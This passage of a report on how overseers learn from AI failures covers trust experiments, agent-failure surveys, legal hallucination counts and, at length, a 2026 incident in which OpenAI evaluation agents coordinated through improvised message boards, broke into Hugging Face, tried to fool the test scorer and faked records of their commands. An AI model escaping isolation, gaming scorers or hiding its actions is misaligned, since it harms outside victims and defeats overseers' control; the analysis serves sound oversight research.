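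Guillory and Geraci (2013) found that corrections reduced people's reliance on false information more when they came from a trustworthy source. The source's expertise made little difference. This is a problem for post-mortems, because the organisation responsible usually knows most about the incident but also has the most reason to play it down. Readers who still partly believe the first account may doubt the correction, sometimes with good reason. Evidence that outsiders can check, such as the relevant part of a log, would give them a better reason to change their minds.

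Participants in these experiments usually answered questions within the same session and had no professional interest in the events. An overseer who has already changed a procedure because of the first account might find it harder to abandon that account, or might examine the correction more carefully. The experiments can't show which is more likely.

### Explanations that raise trust too much

Even a correct explanation can mislead people about how reliable a system is. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students decide whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each picture. Students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. The researchers told some students why the aid might err, for example that it could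 mistake a human-like shadow for a soldier. These students trusted and relied on the aid more, including when its record did not justify this.

It can be reasonable to trust an aid somewhat more after learning why it makes mistakes. If shadows cause all of its mistakes, a person who knows this can ignore the aid on pictures with shadows and trust it on the rest. But the explanation may account for only a few of the mistakes. Suppose the aid is wrong on 30 of 100 pictures and human-like shadows cause five of those errors. Someone who ignores the aid on those five pictures and follows it on the other 95 will still encounter 25 errors, a rate of 26%, which is only slightly below the original 30%.

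An incident report that gives a convincing cause could have the same effect. An overseer who learns that the deletion followed a rejected credential might watch for rejected credentials and relax about everything else. To judge whether that is safe, they need to know what share of the agent's known failures began that way. If the share is two in 20, the cause is worth fixing, but fixing it doesn't justify trusting the agent with other tasks. A report that explains one incident well should also state how many others that explanation doesn't cover.

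### Apologies and accounts from the system itself

An AI system can produce its own account of a failure within seconds, and users may read it before anyone has investigated. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 online participants to choose between a chatbot's apologies for three kinds of mistake. The chatbot gave the wrong time for a reservation, suggested careers in nursing or teaching to a woman interested in problem-solving, or cited an article that didn't exist. In a rote apology, it said only "I'm sorry". In an explanatory one, it added a cause, such as a mix-up over time zones, and in an empathic one, it acknowledged the effect on the user.

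Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured the empathic apology after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented citation. The explanation for the citation, that the chatbot produces answers from patterns in its training data without checking them, was arguably the most useful to an overseer because it applies to far more than one citation. The time-zone explanation, for example, applies only to a narrow group of errors.

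People were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after it gave the wrong time than after it invented a citation or gave biased advice. This was sensible, because an invented citation is a reason to doubt other citations, while a time-zone error is little reason to doubt answers that don't involve time. The three mistakes did not differ significantly in how much they angered people or put them off using the chatbot again.

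An apology that people prefer may not improve their calibration. In every scenario, the chatbot followed its apology with a correct answer and the fictional user thanked it. Participants never saw it apologise and then repeat the mistake, and they didn't have to predict its later accuracy. The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves. A deployed chatbot generates explanations much as it generates other text, so they can be wrong too. An engineer who asks an agent why it deleted a table should check the answer against the log before putting it in a report.

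Robots also get better ratings when they report their failures, even if the report contains almost no information. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot arm that failed on three of them by freezing, misplacing a piece or failing to grip it. After a failure, the robot either carried on without comment, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing, or named the fault and, if it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, also corrected the error. Participants rated the robot higher on trust and intelligence when it gave either the vague or the specific message than when it gave none, particularly after failures of placing and gripping.

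A robot that notices its own failures is more useful than one that doesn't, so part of this extra trust was justified. But the researchers had planned every failure, so the message always came at the right moment. A real system can only report the failures it detects. Overseers who get used to prompt reports may treat the absence of a report as a sign that nothing has failed, and so miss the failures the system didn't detect. An organisation could use a seeded test to measure how many planted failures the system reports, and so learn how far overseers can rely on the absence of a report.

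In the same experiment, trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the robot kept making the same mistake than when it made different kinds of mistakes. This may be reasonable, because one recurring fault is easier to predict and work around than three different ones. However, an identical failure after a detailed apology also shows that knowing the cause did not prevent a repeat.

Promises to improve carry a greater risk of losing trust if the system fails again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two earlier studies of robots that made such promises. In the study by Karli and colleagues, a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did. In the study by Nesset and colleagues, a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. Readers may react similarly when a company claims in a post-mortem that an incident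 cannot happen again, but companies and robots are different enough that this needs its own test.

### Reading many incidents at once

One study used real AI incident reports, but its readers were students. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of press and other reports about harm or near harm from AI. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, built an 80-minute university class around it. Each student looked through ten incidents, chose one and answered questions about it. Teams then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Of the 36 students, 30 completed questionnaires before and after the class.

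After the class, more students chose safety, or accountability and governance, as the most urgent issue in deploying AI, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. Two-thirds said the exercise had increased their motivation for the course. Several called some of the incidents unexpected, and one had not realised how many happened in industries where they did not expect them.

The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the reports from that of the teaching and discussion. Some of the researchers also taught the course, and students may have wanted to please them. The questions alone might have drawn attention to accountability, because students had to say who was responsible for each incident and how those involved had dealt with it, including whether anyone had faced a penalty. Five of the ten students with earlier training in AI ethics chose accountability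 and governance afterwards, compared with one of the 20 without it, so readers with different backgrounds may have drawn different lessons from similar material.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that the students' concerns shifted towards safety because so many of the database's entries describe failures such as self-driving car crashes. If so, the students' sense of what was urgent partly reflected which incidents journalists cover and volunteers submit.

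The researchers asked students about their priorities but did not test whether the students could predict when a system would fail. Most students still believed that AI experts should address harms, but the database did not give them a better idea of how to do so. In an exercise for overseers, participants might instead identify the condition that triggered each failure and consider whether their own system could encounter it.

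The construction staff and disaster experts were the closest to working overseers in these experiments, but they did not read about AI. The students, who did read about AI, were not responsible for any system. Even a clear gain in awareness would not guarantee better checking. Bahner and colleagues warned engineering students that an aid was imperfect, but most of those students still did not notice the first time it failed to raise an alarm.

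## Field data and surveys on what people do after AI failures

Most experiments give participants two or three ways to respond to a failure, such as rejecting an answer or lowering a bid. At work, people can also rewrite a system's instructions, restrict its access or stop using it. Surveys and usage records cover these responses, but a habit someone had before the failure can be mistaken for something they learned from it.

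### What users of AI agents remember and change

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities. With a language model's help, they found 6,623 descriptions of agents carrying out tasks in ways their users had not expected, and sorted these into 23 kinds of failure. They then surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each participant read about five kinds of failure and said, for each, whether they had experienced it, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and whether they would keep delegating work afterwards.

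Before reading any of this, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the kind the researchers were studying, and their stories covered 14 of the 23 kinds. The stories were a poor guide to which failures people had experienced. Of the 16 participants later asked about agents that flatter or apologise too much, 13 had experienced this, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Reddit posts were also a poor guide. Of the 17 participants asked about agents that give in to a user despite contrary evidence, 15 had experienced this, but it made up only 1.4% of the failures on Reddit. Across the 23 kinds, how often a failure appeared in the stories or the posts did not correlate with the share of participants who had experienced it.

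Each participant told only one story, and people naturally choose a memorable one, so a close match was unlikely. But overseers do much the same when they judge an agent from memory. A manager who asks a team whether anything has gone wrong lately will probably hear about the dramatic failures, and would learn more by asking about each kind of failure on a list. Even a list shows only who has ever encountered a failure, so someone who encountered it once in 5,000 tasks counts the same as someone who encounters it every week.

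Participants thought that the more serious kinds of failure were harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 kinds. They rated bypassing a security control as the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, and only 5 of the 17 people asked about it said they had experienced it. The survey didn't test whether participants would miss these failures, and some may have rated a failure as serious because it was hidden. If participants are right, though, overseers get fewer chances to learn about the more serious failures.

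People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who found it plausible but had not experienced it. They also rated it 0.48 points easier to notice and were 0.87 points more willing to keep delegating. Mittal and colleagues suggest that the failure seems less severe to experienced users because they have found practical fixes. If those fixes work, the lower seriousness ratings are well calibrated.

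The survey could also produce this pattern even if nobody had learned anything, because people can report only the failures they noticed. If half the failures of some kind are silent, people who had an obvious one will call that kind easy to notice, while people who had only a silent one will say they have never experienced it. The researchers also recruited people who still used agents often, so the sample left out anyone who stopped using them after a serious failure. The results fit the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers who knew of incidents approved more actions without close review, but that survey has a similar problem establishing cause and effect.

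Participants also described longer-term changes they had made or would make. Among the changes described by people who had experienced the failure, the most common was changing the agent's instructions, at 36%. People tended to restrict permissions after an agent overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand after it misreported what it had done. One participant, whose agent had gone beyond its task, began reading every list of changes before accepting it instead of trusting the agent's summary. People who had only imagined a failure chose to restrict permissions more often than those who had experienced one.

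New instructions are quick to write, which suits minor failures, but they are weak protection against serious ones because agents sometimes don't follow them. Violations of explicit instructions were the second most common kind of failure reported on Reddit, at 13%. An engineer who removes the token's permission to delete live tables doesn't have to rely on the agent following an instruction not to delete them. The survey didn't follow participants to find out whether their changes lasted or prevented a repeat.

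### Overriding wrong scores without knowing about the fault

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers study how professionals worked with advice that was sometimes wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. The fault sometimes made the tool read entries in those records as zero, so some families' scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017.

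The workers did use the tool. It marked a case for mandatory investigation when it predicted a high enough risk that the child would have to leave home, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the case. Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have met this threshold, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

The workers did not follow the tool blindly, though. They investigated 66% of all the cases it marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They overrode the other 43%, even though each override needed approval.

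Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. This extra attention seems to have been well placed, since more than half of the underscored cases they investigated led the county to provide services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range. Scores that were too high had less effect on what workers did, except at the very top of the scale. A plausible reason is that a call reporting little doesn't contradict a high score as clearly as an alarming call contradicts a low one.

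De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the other information workers had. Workers heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family history that the tool had misread was still correct. They had also learned to do the job before the tool existed, and people trained with it from the start might not do as well. The tool displayed only a score. Showing the information behind it might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

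The workers caught many errors, but the study can't show that they learned from them. The county discovered the fault only some time after introducing the tool, so the workers were not responding to a known failure. Someone who heard a frightening call and disregarded a score of 12 may never have concluded that the tool was faulty. The study also didn't report whether overrides became more accurate over time.

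Overseers can therefore correct a system's mistakes without an accurate mental model of it, as long as they have a separate source of information about each case. An engineer who approves a deletion based only on the agent's own summary has no such source, so they depend much more on knowing where the agent fails.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In 2026 Anthropic published data on how people's oversight of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. According to Blockchain News, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for new users.

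CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* includes a summary by Anthropic that describes experienced users as stepping in only when needed. Usage records can't confirm this because they don't show when people should have interrupted. If the description is accurate, it would be good calibration, since a user who has learned that the agent edits files reliably can stop approving edits, watch the work as a whole and interrupt when something looks wrong.

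Two engineers can interrupt an agent equally often but differ in how many of its serious mistakes they stop. Suppose each interrupts 9 turns in 100, and the agent makes a serious mistake in 4 of those 100. One engineer stops all four mistakes, along with five turns that were fine. The other interrupts nine turns because the agent is slow or has misunderstood the request, and misses all four mistakes. Complaints about wasted time and money, and about agents stopping too soon, were the largest group in Mittal and colleagues' Reddit data, at 29% of failures, so at least some interruptions are probably like the second engineer's.

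Interruptions could also rise without users paying more attention. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request. Once the agent no longer asks for approval, the user has to interrupt it instead, so part of the increase may be objections that users would previously have made by refusing.

Longer turns could have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that the agent took about 5 actions per message from novices and 12 per message from experts. If turns grow by that much with experience, then over 100 turns new users interrupt 5 times in 500 actions (1%) and experienced users 9 times in 1,200 (0.75%). The interruption rate per action would then fall even though the rate per turn rises. This comparison is rough because the study measured expertise in the task, and someone can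 use an agent 750 times without gaining that expertise.

The switch from approving to interrupting also matters more for some actions than for others, because users approve a command before it runs but usually interrupt afterwards. They can undo a bad edit they notice a minute late, but a deleted table may be lost for good, however closely they were watching.

People seem to check some requests more carefully than others. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections may have come from users changing their minds about the task, and plans probably give users more to object to than routine commands do. But users may also check the plan and then leave the details to the agent, which works well unless the agent departs from the plan. In the Reddit data, 11.5% of the failures were departures from the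 expected course, often from a plan the user had approved.

None of these figures track the same users before and after an incident. People who lost data early may have stopped using the agent long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. Default settings also affect how often users approve actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026), a reprint of Anthropic's report, notes that Claude Code required approval for every action by default, so some users may simply have changed the setting to suit their preferences. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced that default with an automatic check for most individual and team plans, so a drop in user approvals after that date is weak evidence of greater trust.

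The agents and their tasks were also changing. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so it was probably reasonable for them to intervene less often. But between October 2025 and April 2026, the estimated value of the average task that users gave to Claude Code rose by 27%. An agent that fails less often may need as much checking as before if its work is more valuable.

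The study of 400,000 sessions also looked at sessions in which something went wrong, such as a failed test or a complaint from the user. Novices gave up without any code written in 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Experts reached a verified success in 15% and novices in 4%. These gaps remained among similar tasks from the same month. However, a language model rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Someone who caught a mistake was therefore more likely to be rated an expert, which would by itself create some of the link between expertise and recovery.

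### Invented citations in court filings

In June 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two New York lawyers and their firm for a brief that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. Few AI failures have had as much publicity within one profession. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the story would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

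The number of similar cases appears to support that second thought. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It held 1,455 cases in May 2026. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an article in the American Bar Association's magazine, that the total had reached 2,334 by late November.

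The running total keeps growing, but the number of new cases per quarter has been falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The database listed 117 for the fourth quarter at the time of Robert's article, a little over halfway through the quarter, though some recent decisions may not have been added yet. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. If that is right, the decline is weak evidence that lawyers learned from *Mata*, just as the earlier rise was weak evidence that they hadn't.

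At the start of June 2026, the database held 1,058 US cases, about 60% of which involved people representing themselves, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) puts the share at 64% in a British collection that includes suspected cases, with lawyers accounting for 18%. Someone contesting a benefits decision without a lawyer may never have heard of *Mata* or its warning, which is a different problem from a lawyer reading about the case and still failing to check.

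The count also lacks an exposure count, here the number of filings people prepared with AI, which has almost certainly grown a great deal since 2023. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold while invented citations grew fourfold, the rate of invented citations per filing would have fallen by 60%. The survey can't show how many AI-assisted filings there were, because it counts users rather than filings and leaves out people who have no lawyer.

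Courts may have become better at catching invented citations, too. Other courts had cited *Mata* 265 to 289 times by June 2026, depending on the legal database, so many judges now know to look for them. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Such a rule could raise the number of recorded cases by prompting courts to check more citations, or lower it by prompting filers to check more before they submit.

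Lawyers may also have learned too narrow a lesson. A lawyer who concluded from *Mata* that ChatGPT invents cases might have switched to a specialised legal research product and stopped checking. A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that such products gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. The products have probably improved since, but someone can respond to an incident in this way and still be exposed to the same kind of failure.

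Scientific papers offer a better basis for a rate, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection instead of waiting for someone to complain. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that 146,932 citations in 2025 were invented. Invented references became much more common after language models came into wide use, both in number and as a share of all references. But the audit counts all references, and most authors may not have used AI to write theirs. The share could rise because more authors used AI, even if each of them checked more carefully than before.

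### Separating learning from growth in use and better models

The number of recorded court cases is the product of four quantities: the number of filings drafted with AI, the share of those drafts that contain an invented citation, the share of those that the filer fails to correct, and the share of those that a court catches and records. Only the third quantity measures how well people check. In the following hypothetical example, recorded cases double from 200 to 400 in three ways.

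| Situation | Filings drafted with AI | Drafts with an invented citation | Share the filer fails to correct | Share that courts record | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 10% | 50% | 20% | 200 |
| Filers check more carefully | 80,000 | 10% | 25% | 20% | 400 |
| Models improve and checking stays the same | 80,000 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 400 |
| Models improve, filers check less and courts catch more | 80,000 | 2.5% | 80% | 25% | 400 |

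Checking less can be reasonable when models improve. If looking up a brief's citations costs $50 of a lawyer's time and filing an invented one costs $5,000, checking is worthwhile when more than 1% of drafts contain one. The filers in the last row are therefore complacent if the rate is 2.5%, but they would be right to stop checking if it is 0.5%, unless an invented citation would also ruin their reputation or lose their client's case.

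The same uncertainty applies to coding agents. When users approve fewer actions, they may have learned which ones are safe, the agent may have improved, or they may have started giving it different work. Comparing the periods before and after one incident would narrow this down only if little else changed. After a deletion, a company may well restrict the agent's permissions, update the model and ask everyone to be careful in the same week. A drop in failures the following month could come from any of these changes. Failures are also likely to drop somewhat by chance, because people tend to investigate after an unusually bad month.

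An organisation could get better evidence by comparing people who used the same version of the agent at the same time. Suppose one team hears about the deletion in March and another in April. If the first team starts opening more data commands in March and the second doesn't until April, better models and growth in use are unlikely to be the reason, since both would have affected the two teams alike. A seeded test each month would show whether the people who opened more commands also caught more of the dangerous ones.

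Unlike laboratory experiments, field data show which responses people choose when nobody has set the options for them. The experiments on diagnostic aids measured how many readings a student opened, but Mittal and colleagues' participants often changed the agent's instructions or permissions instead. Someone who takes away an agent's access to live data may then justifiably check its commands less, but a study that measured only checks would classify this as complacency.

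## Case reports: what AI companies and investigators learned from incidents

Surveys and usage records show what people did after AI failures but rarely what they believed beforehand. A good report on a single incident can show those beliefs, because explaining the incident usually requires identifying what people had wrongly assumed.

The best-documented case occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability, not in a released product, and OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards that its products have.

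The evaluation, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead communicated through a message board they had made, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

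### Six accounts in six weeks

The public learned about the attack in stages. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible. Hugging Face published a detailed post-mortem on July 27, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on August 5, and Willison (2026) turned the video into a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The fullest accounts, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and the METR–Redwood report, came out on August 26. OpenAI's report had a shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

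| Date in 2026 | Account | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face's disclosure | Autonomous agents had carried out the break-in, but nobody knew which model they ran on |
| July 21 | OpenAI's admission | The agents were OpenAI's and had been looking for test solutions |
| July 27 | Hugging Face's post-mortem | The attack lasted from July 9 to July 13 and took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed |
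| August 5 | OpenAI's Black Hat talk | Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI discovered its own role only on July 20 |
| August 26 | OpenAI's technical report | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June |
| August 26 | METR–Redwood report | About 1,200 agents had communicated, and most of the attackers wanted to learn how the test was scored |

The companies and investigators learned different lessons, partly because they had seen different things. Hugging Face's staff had to analyse an attack quickly and had assumed they could use commercial AI models, but the models' safety rules blocked much of the work. They switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and Hugging Face advised other companies to have one ready before an incident. OpenAI's technical report says security teams should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous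 human direction. Both lessons help people who defend systems against agents. Overseers who run agents would learn more from the METR–Redwood report, which gives them a reason to ask whether agents meant to work separately can reach each other.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had several chances to correct their beliefs before July 11, when the agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to similar behaviour, which they traced to an ExploitGym evaluation. According to OpenAI's technical report, on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded the service they were using as a message board, and it failed on July 4. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials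 and blocked the weaknesses it had found. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the messages. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

People at OpenAI had noticed the behaviour, and partly explained it, two weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who dealt with the failed service in July did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They saw a damaged service and repaired it. Such a repair stops agents from using the same weakness again, but it doesn't help much if they respond by looking for another.

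Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that each team saw a different kind of problem. A researcher might see odd model behaviour, a security team suspicious credentials and an infrastructure team a service that had stopped working. Singh also draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems manageable, and each decision to proceed made the next one easier. The two explanations call for different remedies. OpenAI needed better communication if its leaders never heard about the message board, or a stricter rule for stopping if the responders in June understood what they had found and judged it acceptable. The technical report contains some evidence for both explanations, and Singh notes that the staff's reasons for continuing still need scrutiny.

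OpenAI's two documents also describe the missed warnings differently. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the OpenAI summary says that they "should have", and only the summary's wording admits a mistake. The summary mentions what the internal team saw in May but not the advice of June 27, so a person who read only the summary might conclude that the warnings never reached anyone whose job was to respond to them.

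Even Hugging Face's public disclosure did not immediately lead OpenAI to suspect its own agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had written in the disclosure that the unknown model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an open-weight one without restrictions. This may have led OpenAI's staff to picture a criminal misusing a model, and so given them less reason to look at the company's own evaluations.

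OpenAI now uses AI to monitor what agents write while they reason. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic for the next incident, because OpenAI used what it learned from this one to make the monitor better at spotting the same behaviour. An earlier alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the June alert did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

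### Five things an investigator had wrong

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR–Redwood investigators, later listed five things she had been "very wrong about" when she began. She started a week before the Black Hat talk, so she had only the early accounts. Her list is a rare record of what an expert believed about an AI incident before and after seeing the evidence.

| Subject | What Cotra had believed | What she found | Likely source of the error |
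|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | A few agents had escaped separately, or one agent had created several helpers | About 1,200 separate agents had communicated, and about 700 had attacked | The early accounts gave no number, and she filled the gap |
| Messages | Reports of agents leaving "notes" probably described something routine | Agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board alone | Her own assumption |
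| Motive | The agents wanted to steal answers | Most wanted to learn about the automated scorer | OpenAI's admission |
| Cooperation | She states no earlier belief | Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help others | The early accounts barely touched on it |
| Concealment | Agents had not been known to hide misbehaviour in sophisticated ways | Agents worked hard to falsify the records of their own actions | Experience of earlier incidents |

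Other people made the same mistake about scale. In its admission, OpenAI mentioned a combination of models but not the number of agents, and it sometimes referred to "the model" as if there were only one. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted an outside expert who asked whether the "top-level agent" had known about the hacking, a question that assumes one agent was in charge. After the investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with "one or two agents". When a report omits a number, readers are likely to fill it in from more familiar cases, so even a rough figure such as "hundreds" would have helped.

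The reports about messages were accurate, but Cotra explained them away. She supposed that the "notes" were a garbled reference to the summaries an agent writes for itself during a long task, or that agents had occasionally come across each other's files. It is reasonable to doubt a vague report, but as a result, correct information hardly changed her belief. A single example of one agent answering another might have changed it more.

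The mistake about motive came almost directly from OpenAI. Its admission said the agents were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. After reading public material about ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they wanted to find out how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

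Cotra's correction may go slightly too far. She wrote that most of the attackers were trying to learn about the scorer, "not to get answer keys". But Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI system assigned these motives, and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. Some agents may have wanted the records for reasons other than finding a solution. Still, the figures suggest that both motives were common. OpenAI's August summary describes both, while its technical report still emphasises the search for solutions.

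The cooperation between agents was striking, but only 21 of the 100 had helping other agents as a motive for attacking. Readers who mainly remember that agents sacrificed themselves for a "collective" would misunderstand why most of them took part.

Cotra's expectation about concealment was based on a record in which nobody had seen sophisticated attempts. That record is weak evidence if earlier agents were less able to hide what they did or had less reason to. About 7% of the transcripts in the investigation contained commands that agents had faked, although all the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In its technical report, by contrast, OpenAI said that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two reports may describe different records. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication,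 so they had no chance to resolve the difference. An overseer who relies on transcripts needs to know exactly which records agents could alter.

Early accounts also encouraged a mistake that is not on Cotra's list, the belief that the agents didn't know the attack was outside their task. In July, Forlini suggested that the models might not have considered their actions cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who was struck by how cautious the agent had been. The METR–Redwood investigators later found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They found no agent that had concluded it was allowed, and at least one that refused to take part because the activity was malicious. This part of the analysis covered only 10 to 30 transcripts at a time, but that is enough to rule out simple ignorance as the explanation.

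### A reader who changed his account in print

Cotra wrote her list after the investigation, and people don't always remember their earlier beliefs accurately. One of the five errors is better documented, because the columnist Casey Newton had published it. In July, he wrote in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that the models had hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. About a month later, he wrote in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that the investigation had corrected this error.

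In this case, new evidence clearly changed a reader's belief, but the correction lost detail as it spread. Newton quoted Cotra's summary of the motive and left out the figures for the 100 agents, so people who read only the column would probably conclude that the answers hadn't mattered.

Cotra also predicted that within six months, frontier agents would probably be able to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. She wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. The investigation supports these conclusions less directly than it supports her corrections, because they depend on how fast AI improves and on what agents will want to do. The six-month forecast is specific enough to test, though a truly hidden presence would be hard to detect. There is no scale for checking whether an incident was more than halfway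 to a takeover.

### What the investigators could not see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions. These did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company had handled the incident. The investigators also could not examine the following week, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems. The public's information about that week comes mainly from OpenAI. The writer Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, pointed out that the public evidence does not rule out agents having set up a lasting presence in those systems, although he doubted that they had.

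The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove any information from their report that was not already public. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from letting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings. Their independence was limited because OpenAI controlled the data, the period and the redactions. Singh argues that outside evaluators should also be able to examine a company's decisions, and should not risk losing access when their conclusions are unwelcome.

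OpenAI had restricted access to the experimental model, so the investigators could not run it. They could read what the agents had done but could not change the conditions and see whether the agents would do it again. For example, they could not test whether the attack would still have happened if every task had been possible.

The investigators also had far too much to read, with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so AI agents did most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked for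 a second review, another AI agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, partly because other agents had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out.

The investigators' own understanding changed as they got more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. They did not receive a broader set of 1,196 until their third visit. They then learned that "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. They had thought it referred to a stage of a project.

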